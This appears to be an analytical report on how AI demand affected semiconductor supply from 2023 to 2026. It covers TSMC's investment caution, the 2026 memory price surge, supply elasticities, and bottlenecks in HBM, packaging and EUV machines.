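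Customers make the cycle worse by ordering more than they need. When a foundry rations supply, a customer that needs 100 chips may order 150, hoping to get 100, or place the same order with two suppliers. The foundry then sees more demand than exists, and the extra orders disappear once supply improves. TSMC tries to guard against this by asking its customers' customers, mainly cloud companies, about their plans.

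During the pandemic chip shortage, wafer starts rose by 19.0 per cent in 2021 while capacity rose by 8.5 per cent, according to Electronics Media, so more than half of the increase came from using existing fabs more heavily. This was possible partly because wafer starts had fallen in 2019. Equipment spending on 200-millimetre fabs had stayed between $2 billion and $3 billion a year from 2012 to 2019, but was due to reach nearly $4 billion in 2021, according to SEMI's *Global 200mm Fab Capacity Meeting Surging Demand, Address Chip Shortage* (2021). SEMI still expected capacity to grow by only 17 per cent over the four years to 2024.

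Demand had weakened before those four years were up. In March 2023, SEMI (2023) expected 300-millimetre capacity to grow more slowly because demand for memory and logic chips was weak. SEMI (2024) put capacity growth in 2023 at 2 per cent for DRAM and zero for 3D NAND, the memory used for storage. Memory sales then rose by 79 per cent in 2024, to $165.5 billion, according to the SIA, while SEMI expected capacity to grow by only 5 per cent for DRAM and 2 per cent for 3D NAND. With capacity growing so little, most of the increase in sales must have come from higher prices, a shift towards more expensive products, and fuller use of existing fabs.

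The AI boom began during this slump, and TSMC was slow to raise its investment. SemiAnalysis found that the company's capital spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, more than two years after demand for AI chips took off. TSMC spent $101 billion over 2023–2025, about the same as the $100 billion it had planned in 2021 for three years of pandemic-era expansion. It had reason to be careful in 2023, since sales of other chips were weak and it was unclear whether AI demand would last.

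A dominant company also loses less by being cautious than one with strong rivals would. TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, when customers wanted more chips than it could make. If TSMC builds too little capacity, it loses sales, some of which may go to Samsung or Intel, but excess machines would sit idle and depreciate for years. TSMC denies that competitors affect its plans and says that it builds to meet customers' demand.

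### Moving the risk to the customer

A customer can reduce the fab owner's risk by paying in advance or signing a long contract. Suppose a 2-nanometre wafer sells for $30,000, the price IBS predicts, and costs $10,000 to run through the fab, which is roughly what McKinsey's cost shares imply. Each wafer then contributes $20,000 towards the $560,000 invested per wafer of monthly capacity, so full production would recover the investment in 28 months, ignoring interest. A customer that promised to pay for about 80 per cent of the output for three years, whether or not it took the wafers, would remove most of the owner's risk. Prepayment would also supply cash during construction.

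Large AI companies can afford such promises, so chipmakers may not always be as hesitant as they were in 2023. Albrecht and colleagues describe foundries and their customers as already dependent on each other, since both commit money years before they know what demand will be. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers add to this dependence.

A contract that pays for a new fab has to be signed two or three years before production starts and continue for about three years afterwards. Most of Nvidia's commitments are too short for this. They fall in its next fiscal year, so they will mainly pay for output from fabs that already exist or are nearly finished.

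Contracts also protect a chipmaker less when most of them come from one industry. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the customers with the largest commitments would run into trouble at the same time, and a foundry might have to renegotiate to keep them in business. TSMC has kept some flexibility over the timing of its $265 billion investment in Arizona, which Wei told an analyst would depend on the market.

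## What happened when AI demand surged

From 2023 to 2026, AI companies increased their spending on chips far faster than chipmakers could open fabs. They still got much more computing power, partly because TSMC allocated them wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and other products. That source of growth is running out. In memory, where capacity had barely grown since the slump of 2023, most of the extra spending went toward higher prices.

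### How extra spending divides between price and output

Suppose chipmakers supply a quantity Q at price P, with a supply elasticity of ε (epsilon):

Q = k × P^ε

The constant k sets the scale. Spending, S, is price times quantity, so it equals k × P^(1+ε). Rearranging gives the response of output and price to spending:

Q is proportional to S^(ε/(1+ε))

P is proportional to S^(1/(1+ε))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents are one-third and two-thirds. Doubling spending then buys 1.26 times as many chips at 1.59 times the price.

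| Supply elasticity | Chips bought if spending doubles | Price if spending doubles | Spending needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 times | 1.88 times | 2,048 times |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 1.74 times | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |

Nobody would spend 2,000 times as much to get twice as many chips. Buyers would wait for new fabs instead.

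The formula also assumes that the price rises until supply matches demand. A chipmaker can instead hold its price down and choose which customers get the wafers. The others then can't spend the extra money, at least not with that chipmaker. Memory makers let prices rise sharply in 2026, while TSMC seems to have relied more on rationing.

### Where the extra AI chips came from

Epoch AI estimated 3.3-fold annual growth since 2022 by fitting a trend to quarterly chip sales, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate includes the jump of 2023, so the newer figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 is a better guide to the current pace. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant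 and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips went on sale.

SEMI expects the world's wafer capacity to grow by just 5 per cent in 2026. Computing power is growing faster, partly because chips are improving. The computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. The average chip therefore became about 1.56 times as powerful every year, so better chips and more chips contributed almost equally. The split can be quite different over a single quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power doubled. The average TPU was about 21 per cent more powerful, so most of the growth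 came from shipping more chips.

If the number of AI chips grows 1.6-fold a year while the world's wafer capacity grows by 5 per cent, AI chips' share of the world's wafers must grow by about 52 per cent a year, and faster still because newer AI chips tend to contain more silicon. Such growth was possible because the share started out tiny. But AI chips need the most advanced wafers, and they already take most of those.

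Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are moving to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI's share of N3 output will rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026).

TSMC is also adding N3 capacity. In *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, 정 (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports of plans TSMC shared with its suppliers. The reports put N3 capacity at 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027. If capacity rises steadily between those dates and then stays flat, TSMC could make about a third more N3 wafers in 2027 than in 2026.

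The table uses these numbers to give a rough split of next year's growth, on the assumption that AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and AI's share of N3 wafers rises from 59 to 86 per cent. The remaining growth is attributed to computing power per wafer.

| Source of growth from 2026 to 2027 | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| More N3 wafers | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| A larger AI share of those wafers | 1.46 | 0.55 |
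| More computing power per wafer | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.32 |

AI's larger share is the biggest of the three factors, accounting for about two-fifths of the total. The split is least reliable for chips moving between manufacturing processes. When a designer moves an AI chip from TSMC's 5-nanometre lines to N3, AI's share of N3 rises, but the number of wafers used for AI may not. The first two factors are therefore probably smaller for AI chips as a whole than in the table, and computing power per wafer would have to improve faster to keep growth at 2.5-fold.

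### How much reallocation is left

Once AI uses 86 per cent of N3 wafers, switching the rest to AI would increase its wafer supply by only 16 per cent (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). That's about two months of growth at the current pace.

If the share stopped changing, the other two factors in the table would give growth of 1.33 × 1.29, or about 1.7-fold a year. AI computing power would then double every 15 or 16 months instead of every nine. A more optimistic calculation uses the combined capacity of TSMC's N3 and its 2-nanometre process, N2, which is due to rise from 270,000 to 320,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2027, an annual rate of about 40 per cent. If computing power per wafer also grew 1.56-fold a year, as computing power per chip did in the supercomputer data, the total would grow 2.2-fold a year and double in just under 11 months. This growth estimate is probably too high, since some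 of the gain per chip came from using more silicon.

AI chips could also take a growing share of N2, and later of its successors, but this would give them only a little more room to grow. Market Business News reported that high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, already provided 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones provided 21 per cent. If high-performance computing took over all of the smartphone revenue, its own revenue would rise by 31 per cent.

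Phones provide a reserve of wafers for now. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of smartphone N3 wafers to AI would let TSMC make about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's v7 TPUs. The TPU figure is nearly two quarters of shipments at Broadcom's latest rate. Higher memory prices have helped free these wafers, because they make phones more expensive and people buy fewer of them, so TSMC can use the spare wafers for AI chips.

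The supply elasticity of AI chips falls as their share of wafers rises. Extra wafers for AI can come from higher total output or from other customers who buy less when the price goes up. If AI's share is s, the elasticity of total wafer supply is ε, and other customers cut their purchases by d per cent when the price rises by 1 per cent, then:

supply elasticity for AI = (ε + (1 − s) × d) ÷ s

If ε is 0.1, for fabs that are nearly full, and d is 1 (both illustrative round numbers), AI buyers with 10 per cent of the wafers face a supply elasticity of 10, so a 1 per cent rise in price would bring them about 10 per cent more chips. The elasticity falls to 0.83 when they use 60 per cent of the wafers, 0.28 at 86 per cent and 0.1 at 100 per cent. This helps explain how Nvidia could multiply its sales in 2023, when AI used few of the world's wafers and demand for other chips was weak. The same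 increase in spending would buy far fewer extra chips in 2027.

### What TSMC did in 2026

Late each year, TSMC estimates how many machines it will need to buy the next year. By the end of March 2026 it needed 1.5 times as many as it had projected, and by July 1.9 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. The company raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, an increase of only 15 per cent at the midpoint.

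Tom's Hardware suggests that the number of machines isn't proportional to their cost. Timing probably matters too, since TSMC may pay in 2027 for some of the machines it now says it needs. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* gives a consensus forecast of $75 billion for next year's budget, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These forecasts are 21 to 45 per cent above the midpoint for 2026. Huang, the finance chief, declined to give a figure for the next three years when an analyst asked in July.

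TSMC may struggle to spend as much as it planned this year. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, so to reach the bottom of its planned range it would need to spend at least $19.4 billion in the last quarter, 40 per cent more than in the third. If it spends $62 billion and meets its sales forecast, capital spending will be about 35 per cent of revenue, towards the lower end of its usual 30–50 per cent. The surge in demand hasn't led TSMC to invest an unusually large share of its revenue.

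However, TSMC is building or equipping around 20 fabs at once, compared with four or five in the past. Thirteen are in Taiwan and five or six are abroad (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). Morningstar reads July's budget increase as a response to the large cloud companies raising their spending plans for 2027. In this case, then, buyers' plans influenced investment in fabs before the buyers had spent the money.

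NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) gives the dates from TSMC's October call:

| New fab | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab wasn't among the three new 3-nanometre fabs that TSMC listed in July. If it starts production on schedule, it will do so less than two years after it was announced, faster than the two to three years that Wei gave for construction. TSMC can probably do this because it already has a large site in Tainan. Even so, a decision in the second half of 2026 adds nothing to supply before 2028.

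TSMC also expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. This is compatible with the reported rise of only 22 per cent, from 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 110,000 in mid-2027, because N2 entered volume production only in late 2025 and spent most of 2026 far below 90,000. If its capacity rose steadily from almost nothing, it averaged about 45,000 wafers a month in 2026, and an average of 105,000 in 2027 would be more than twice that.

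TSMC doesn't seem to have raised prices as much as it could have during the shortage. S&P Global (2026) noted that TSMC's average wafer prices in the second quarter were below analysts' expectations, although its revenue outlook beat them. Some of the benefit of the shortage therefore went to the companies that received wafers, such as Nvidia, which can charge its customers more than the wafers cost.

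### The memory price rise

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an organisation of chip companies that compiles their sales, puts memory revenue in 2025 at $230 billion. Its forecasts for 2026 rose repeatedly:

| Date of the WSTS forecast | Memory revenue in 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $295 billion | 39% (from a lower 2025 estimate) |
| June 2026 | $804 billion | 250% |
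| August 2026 | about $925 billion | 302% |
| December 2026 | $1,023 billion | 345% |

The first two rows come from WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025) and *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) gives the August figure, which updated the June forecast with actual sales. Much of the increase had happened by then, and memory revenue in the first half of the year was 305 per cent higher than a year earlier. The December forecast appears in Libnanews' *WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

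WSTS attributes the growth both to demand for AI memory and to a sharp rise in average selling prices. Libnanews points out that it published no forecast of how many chips the industry would sell. The split between price and output therefore has to come from arithmetic. Revenue is 4.45 times its 2025 level, so each assumption about output, measured in bits of memory, implies an average price:

| Growth in bits sold in 2026 | Average price compared with 2025 | Implied supply elasticity |
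|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0 times | 0.07 |
| 20% | 3.7 times | 0.14 |
| 30% | 3.4 times | 0.21 |
| 50% | 3.0 times | 0.37 |

Growth of 10 to 30 per cent in bit output seems plausible, because wafer capacity is growing by about 5 per cent and newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. Growth of 50 per cent would be hard to explain. Even at 30 per cent, higher output would account for less than a fifth of the rise in revenue, measured in doublings.

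The elasticities in the table are probably too high. Memory makers would have sold more bits in 2026 even without a price rise, since they had already planned new capacity and denser chips. Comparing the two December forecasts removes most of this planned growth. Within a year, WSTS raised its forecast of 2026 revenue 3.5-fold, and nobody can plan, build and fill a memory fab in that time. If makers produced 10 per cent more bits than planned, prices were 3.2 times as high as WSTS had expected, and the short-run elasticity was only about 0.08. At that elasticity, about 7 cents of each extra dollar spent on memory buys more memory, and the rest goes on higher prices.

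Reports on prices support this reading. TechInsights' *Component Price Landscape Q1 2026* (2026) describes shortages and record average prices, with advanced DRAM and NAND selling faster than companies could make them. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that DRAM prices would rise by 125 per cent in 2026. If all memory prices had risen by that amount, companies would have had to double their output to reach the revenue WSTS now expects, so prices must have risen much further.

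The switch to HBM, the memory in AI processors, has raised DRAM prices by taking up capacity that could have made ordinary memory, as Semicon Leaders Asia's *Omdia Raises 2026 Semiconductor Revenue Forecast on Surging Memory Demand* (2026) explains. Little of the increase in the average price of DRAM can be due to customers switching to a more expensive product. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM was selling for almost the same price as ordinary DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make.

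### Which historical relations held

Memory prices fell for decades, apart from temporary shortages, and many forecasts of computing costs assume that this decline will continue. In 2026, memory prices roughly quadrupled. A model that subtracts a few per cent from chip prices each year would have greatly overestimated how much memory a dollar bought. Prices can rise like this even while manufacturers keep learning and new processes keep lowering the cost of producing a bit.

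Revenue also stopped being a reliable measure of output. WSTS expects the whole chip market to grow by 127 per cent in 2026, with memory providing almost four-fifths of that growth. A forecaster who measured output in dollars would conclude that production had more than doubled in a year when wafer capacity grew by about 5 per cent. Jarrell's *The Semiconductor Cycle Has Split in Two* warns investors about the same mistake. Revenue from logic chips, which WSTS expects to rise by 55 per cent, is a better guide, but its growth still combines more wafers with higher prices and a shift towards expensive AI processors.

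For memory, the link between revenue and investment weakened as well. SEMI, as cited by Jarrell, forecasts that spending in 2026 will rise by 39 per cent on DRAM equipment and by 31 per cent on NAND equipment. With memory revenue at 4.45 times its previous level, equipment spending per dollar of sales falls by about 70 per cent. TSMC's capital intensity, by contrast, stayed within its normal range. A model that assumes a fixed share of revenue goes into new capacity would have worked fairly well for TSMC in 2026 but failed for memory.

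The relationships involving physical capacity held up much better. Output responded very little in the first year, and new fabs still needed years to reach full production. Capacity again grew more slowly than spending on it. Investment also rose fastest where shortages were worst, with increases of 39 and 31 per cent for memory equipment, compared with 19 per cent for foundries and logic chips.

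### Can high prices pay for later capacity?

The money spent on higher prices may not be wasted, because chipmakers can use it to build fabs. The amounts are large enough. TechInsights expects DRAM makers to generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow (what remains after a company has paid for its investments) in 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the whole previous decade, and $1.3 trillion between 2026 and 2028. The 2026 figure alone is almost twice what the world's chipmakers put into capital spending in 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported that Samsung, which makes both memory and logic chips, forecast a rise of more than 780 per cent in its third-quarter operating profit.

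High prices can finance a large expansion, as the objection says, but the same figures show that chipmakers have far more money than they are spending on fabs. So does TSMC, which in the second quarter of 2026 spent 63 per cent of its operating cash flow on capital investment and 20 per cent on dividends. It held $110 billion of cash and securities, enough to cover its capital budget for about 21 months. More profit would not make TSMC build much faster. Higher prices help more by persuading a cautious company that a fab will pay for itself, which depends on prices after the fab opens.

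Suppose a memory fab costs $20 billion to build and $5 billion a year to run, and sells $10 billion of chips a year at normal prices. It pays for itself in four years. If prices triple, it makes $25 billion a year after running costs and pays for itself in under ten months. But a company that approves the fab in late 2026 can't expect full output until about 2029 to 2031. If prices have returned to normal by then, the fab will still need four years at full output to pay for itself, even though profits from the boom funded its construction.

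Forecasters disagree about when prices will ease. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the memory shortage to narrow significantly in 2027 and says the chip market may shrink in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*). Micron said in June that supply would improve gradually in 2028 and that it couldn't yet see when supply would catch up with demand, though as a memory maker it benefits if customers believe shortages will last.

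NAND prices may be the first to fall. In late November, TrendForce forecast that oversupply would lower NAND contract prices in 2027, as 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026) reported. Chinese cloud companies had cut orders for storage drives because they couldn't get enough AI processors to go with them, and phone and computer makers were planning to put less storage in each device. Meanwhile, NAND makers were adding capacity and moving to denser processes.

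TrendForce still expects DRAM to be scarce in 2027, but with smaller price rises each quarter and perhaps none in the second half. Chinese buyers also cut DRAM orders that their long-term contracts didn't cover, and American cloud companies immediately bought the supply this freed. DRAM makers therefore have more reason than NAND makers to keep building, as long as those American companies can keep raising their spending.

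## Inputs that cannot be expanded quickly

An AI chip needs advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging in nearly fixed amounts. Spare packaging can't make up for missing memory, so the scarcest input limits how many chips the industry can finish. When one input lags behind the others, an industry-wide average elasticity overstates how much extra spending would raise AI chip output.

### Why averages mislead

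Suppose each AI chip needs two processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), eight stacks of HBM and one place on a packaging line. If suppliers can provide D dies, M stacks and P places in a month, the number of finished chips is:

chips = min(D ÷ 2, M ÷ 8, P)

If each chip needs two dies, eight memory stacks and one packaging place, then 300,000 dies are enough for 150,000 chips, 800,000 stacks for 100,000, and 120,000 places for 120,000. Memory therefore limits output to 100,000 chips. More dies would not raise output, and 50 per cent more memory would raise it by only 20 per cent, because packaging would then run out.

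Suppose investment doubles the supply of dies and packaging but raises the supply of memory by 10 per cent. The average increase across the three inputs is 70 per cent, but chip output rises by only 10 per cent.

The same problem affects supply elasticities. Making 1 per cent more chips takes 1 per cent more of every input. If an input has supply elasticity ε₁, its price must rise by 1/ε₁ per cent, and if it makes up a share s₁ of the chip's cost, this adds s₁/ε₁ per cent to the total. The elasticity for the whole chip is therefore:

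ε = 1 ÷ (s₁/ε₁ + s₂/ε₂ + …)

Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips cost $52.1 billion in 2025. HBM made up 60 per cent of this, packaging 16 per cent, processor wafers 13 per cent and other parts 10 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity of supply is 0.1 for HBM, 2 for wafers and 4 for everything else. The combined elasticity is then 0.16, the harmonic mean weighted by cost, and doubling spending on components buys 10 per cent more chips. Using the arithmetic mean, 1.4, would wrongly put the increase at 50 per cent.

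### How much of each input AI uses

Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's supply of each input goes into chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It starts with the number of chips each company sold in a quarter and moves their use of components back by 8 to 10 weeks, to roughly when the factories needed them. It adds chips that the companies had made but not sold, including about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200s at the end of 2025. It then calculates the wafers that each model required:

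processor wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that work × share that survive packaging)

A failed package ruins the processor inside it, so packaging faults waste wafers too. If a wafer has room for 30 chips, 70 per cent of them work and 95 per cent of those survive packaging, a million finished chips require about 50,000 wafers.

Epoch AI calculates the total supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated wafer price and adding about a tenth for other manufacturers. It takes packaging capacity from analysts' reports and the size of the HBM market, $35 billion in 2025, from a figure Micron published.

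On these estimates, the four companies used about 90 per cent of the world's HBM in 2025, up from 66 per cent in 2024. They used 87 per cent of CoWoS packaging capacity but only 10 per cent of wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. A second calculation by Epoch AI, with a longer delay for wafers and a simpler treatment of inventories, gives over 90 per cent for both HBM and packaging and 12 per cent for wafers.

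Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks in 2025. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had sold all they could produce that year. This is better evidence of a bottleneck than AI's share of HBM and CoWoS packaging, which would be high even in a glut because few products other than AI chips use either.

The low share of wafers also seems to conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate that AI will take 59 per cent of N3 output in 2026. This is partly because Epoch AI's total includes the 5-nanometre family, which most AI chips still used in 2025. But the number of wafers differs too. Ten per cent of the 2025 supply is about 380,000 wafers, while SemiAnalysis's 59 per cent is about 1.1 million. AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, partly through better chips, so that growth shouldn't have needed almost three times as many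 wafers. SemiAnalysis probably counts more kinds of chips, such as those that connect AI servers.

### Packaging expanded quickly

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI has collected analysts' estimates:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
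| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

TSMC's packaging capacity grew about sevenfold in three years, while the world's wafer capacity grew by 5 to 7 per cent a year. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says capacity grew so fast because packaging is a much simpler process than making the chips (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, March 2026). Packaging capacity also started from a small base, so TSMC could multiply it with a modest part of its capital budget.

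The four companies used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share then fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of 2025, although they made more chips. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) describes packaging constraints as easing further in the first half of 2026.

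AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026), by contrast, reported in July that TSMC had no CoWoS capacity left to sell for the year and that waiting times ran into 2027. Both accounts can be right, because TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for processors and memory that don't exist. Its lines can therefore be fully booked even if packaging isn't what limits output.

### Why HBM uses so much silicon

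A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, according to Huxiu's *AI“芯片荒”蔓延，或成中美科技角力“最大变量* (2026). HBM chips need room for thousands of vertical connections and for the circuits that move data in and out, which leaves less room for storage. Stacking also wastes chips, because one faulty layer can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 11 per cent of stacks fail.

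Memory makers can increase HBM output without building a fab by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Suppose a company processes 100 wafers, and each holds either three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. With 20 wafers of HBM, it makes 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary DRAM. Moving 10 more wafers to HBM raises HBM output by 50 per cent and cuts DRAM output by 12.5 per cent. The next 50 per cent rise in HBM would cut the remaining DRAM output by 21 per cent.

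Other DRAM buyers are already getting less. Huxiu cites forecasts that the PC market will shrink by 11 per cent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 per cent. Because HBM can take wafers from other DRAM, its supply is more elastic than total DRAM supply for now, but it will become less elastic as HBM's share of the wafers grows.

AI chips also need more memory than they used to. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its B300 has 288, so replacing each H100 with a B300 would require 3.6 times as much HBM. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that current investment could later leave memory makers with too much capacity, which gives them a reason to limit expansion.

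### How the bottleneck has moved

The main limit on AI computing power has changed several times since 2023. CoWoS packaging was the scarcest input into chips until early 2025. By the end of that year, the scarcest was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the four companies were using 97 per cent of the supply. Outside chip making, a shortage of electricity for data centres also held back many buyers in 2024 and 2025.

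By 2026, chips had become the main concern again. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that company leaders consistently named AI chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on their plans. It quotes a Broadcom executive who said that TSMC was reaching its capacity limits and had become a bottleneck. According to gentic.news' *CNAS Report*, the think tank called chip production a "binding constraint on the pace of the AI compute buildout".

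Executives have an interest in blaming their suppliers, but rental prices support their claims. Patel reports that some AI labs have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s for two to three years, although the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If electricity were the tightest limit, data centres would want to replace old chips such as the H100 with more efficient ones, and H100 rents should fall.

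CNAS adds that the tightest limit for any one company depends on the contracts and equipment it already has. A company with empty data centres needs chips, while one with chips in storage needs power. An analyst quoted by gentic.news expects chips to be the short-term limit and electricity the long-term one.

The Institute for Progress reports that wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging are all heavily oversubscribed in 2026, and that some customers have offered twice the normal price. Expanding only one of these would therefore raise chip output less than expanding packaging did in 2025, when wafers were still plentiful.

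### How ASML makes EUV machines

Patel expects extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. ASML builds each one from four main parts. The light source fires lasers at falling droplets of tin, which give off EUV light. About 18 curved mirrors, made by the German company Zeiss and its partners, focus the light. One moving stage holds the mask with the circuit pattern, and another holds the wafer. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, and each new layer has to line up with the last to within about 3 nanometres.

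ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it and rebuilds it in the customer's fab. This takes many months. Patel estimates that ASML's supply chain has over 10,000 companies and that Zeiss has fewer than 1,000 people doing this work, all of them highly specialised. New staff take a long time to train.

Suppliers' caution also compounds along the chain. Patel says that suppliers tend to plan for less growth than their customers predict. If each of four successive suppliers plans for 80 per cent of the growth that its customer plans for, the last plans for only 41 per cent of the growth that the first customer expects.

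ASML (2026) said in July that it had capacity for around 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026. (Low-NA is the standard type. High-NA machines print finer details, but TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030 or 2031.) ASML planned to increase this capacity by 30 per cent for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028. In *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), Tom's Hardware says ASML shipped 44 low-NA machines in 2025 and calculates that these increases would allow about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

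These increases don't require new cleanrooms, but larger ones would depend on suppliers, according to StatementDog's summary of ASML's July call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to make more in 2028, as dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reported.

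Annual shipments would grow 2.5-fold between 2025 and 2028, which is fast for such a complicated machine. But the number of wafers that fabs can print depends on all the machines in use. Patel estimates that number of machines at 250 to 300 in early 2026. Adding ASML's planned output to a starting total of 275 gives growth of about 25 per cent a year.

### The gigawatt ceiling

Patel measures the limit by the electrical power, in gigawatts, of the data centres that a year's output of AI chips could fill. He estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers need fewer passes each and bring the total to roughly 2 million.

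He assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

A gigawatt of AI chips therefore needs 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000, or about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He expects ASML to deliver about 70 machines in 2026, rising to 100 in 2030, bringing the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, these could produce 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, about a quarter of that.

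The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | AI chips per year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 GW |
| Only machines delivered before 2030 count | 170 GW |
| ASML follows its new plan, then stays at 110 machines a year | 215 GW |
| Other products use 30 per cent of machine time | 140 GW |
| Machines average 150 wafers an hour | 400 GW |
| Machines reach 230 wafers an hour | 610 GW |

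Machine speed makes by far the largest difference. Tom's Hardware reports 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model and up to 260 for one due in early 2027. Machines in real fabs run slower because many layers need a longer exposure than the one used for the rating, and older machines are slower. Still, 75 wafers an hour looks low for 2030, and Patel says he left out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple.

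The number of passes per wafer could change too. According to StatementDog's summary, new generations of DRAM use more EUV layers, which would lower the ceiling. The amount of computing per gigawatt can also change. If a later chip does twice as many operations for the same electricity, 200 gigawatts of those chips would provide twice as much computing.

Fabs may run short before EUV machines do. At Patel's rate, 200 gigawatts a year would take about 920,000 leading-edge wafers a month. TSMC's N3 and N2 capacity is due to reach 320,000 by mid-2027. Adding capacity for the other 600,000 would cost about $340 billion, using IBS's estimate of $560,000 per monthly wafer at 2 nanometres. At the roughly $46 billion TSMC is spending on advanced processes in 2026, the expansion would take about seven years. The industry would have to double this spending to finish by the end of 2030, and it would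 also need many more memory fabs.

This makes 200 gigawatts a plausible upper bound for 2030, though the reasons go beyond the supply of EUV machines. That is also far above today's output. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2026, which at 3.5 machines per gigawatt would occupy about 70 EUV machines, or a quarter of those in use. The 20-gigawatt figure may be too high, since Epoch AI estimates that the whole stock of AI chips at the start of the year was only a little over 10 gigawatts. Either way, AI chips could still take machine time from other products, so EUV is not yet the tightest limit.

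### Ways round a shortage

The minimum formula assumes that an AI chip requires a fixed mix of inputs. Designers can change the mix if they have enough time and the scarce input becomes expensive enough. Switching suppliers is slow because a chipmaker has to test new materials for months and the alternative supplier is often fully booked, as Moody's *Semiconductors in 2026* (2026) notes.

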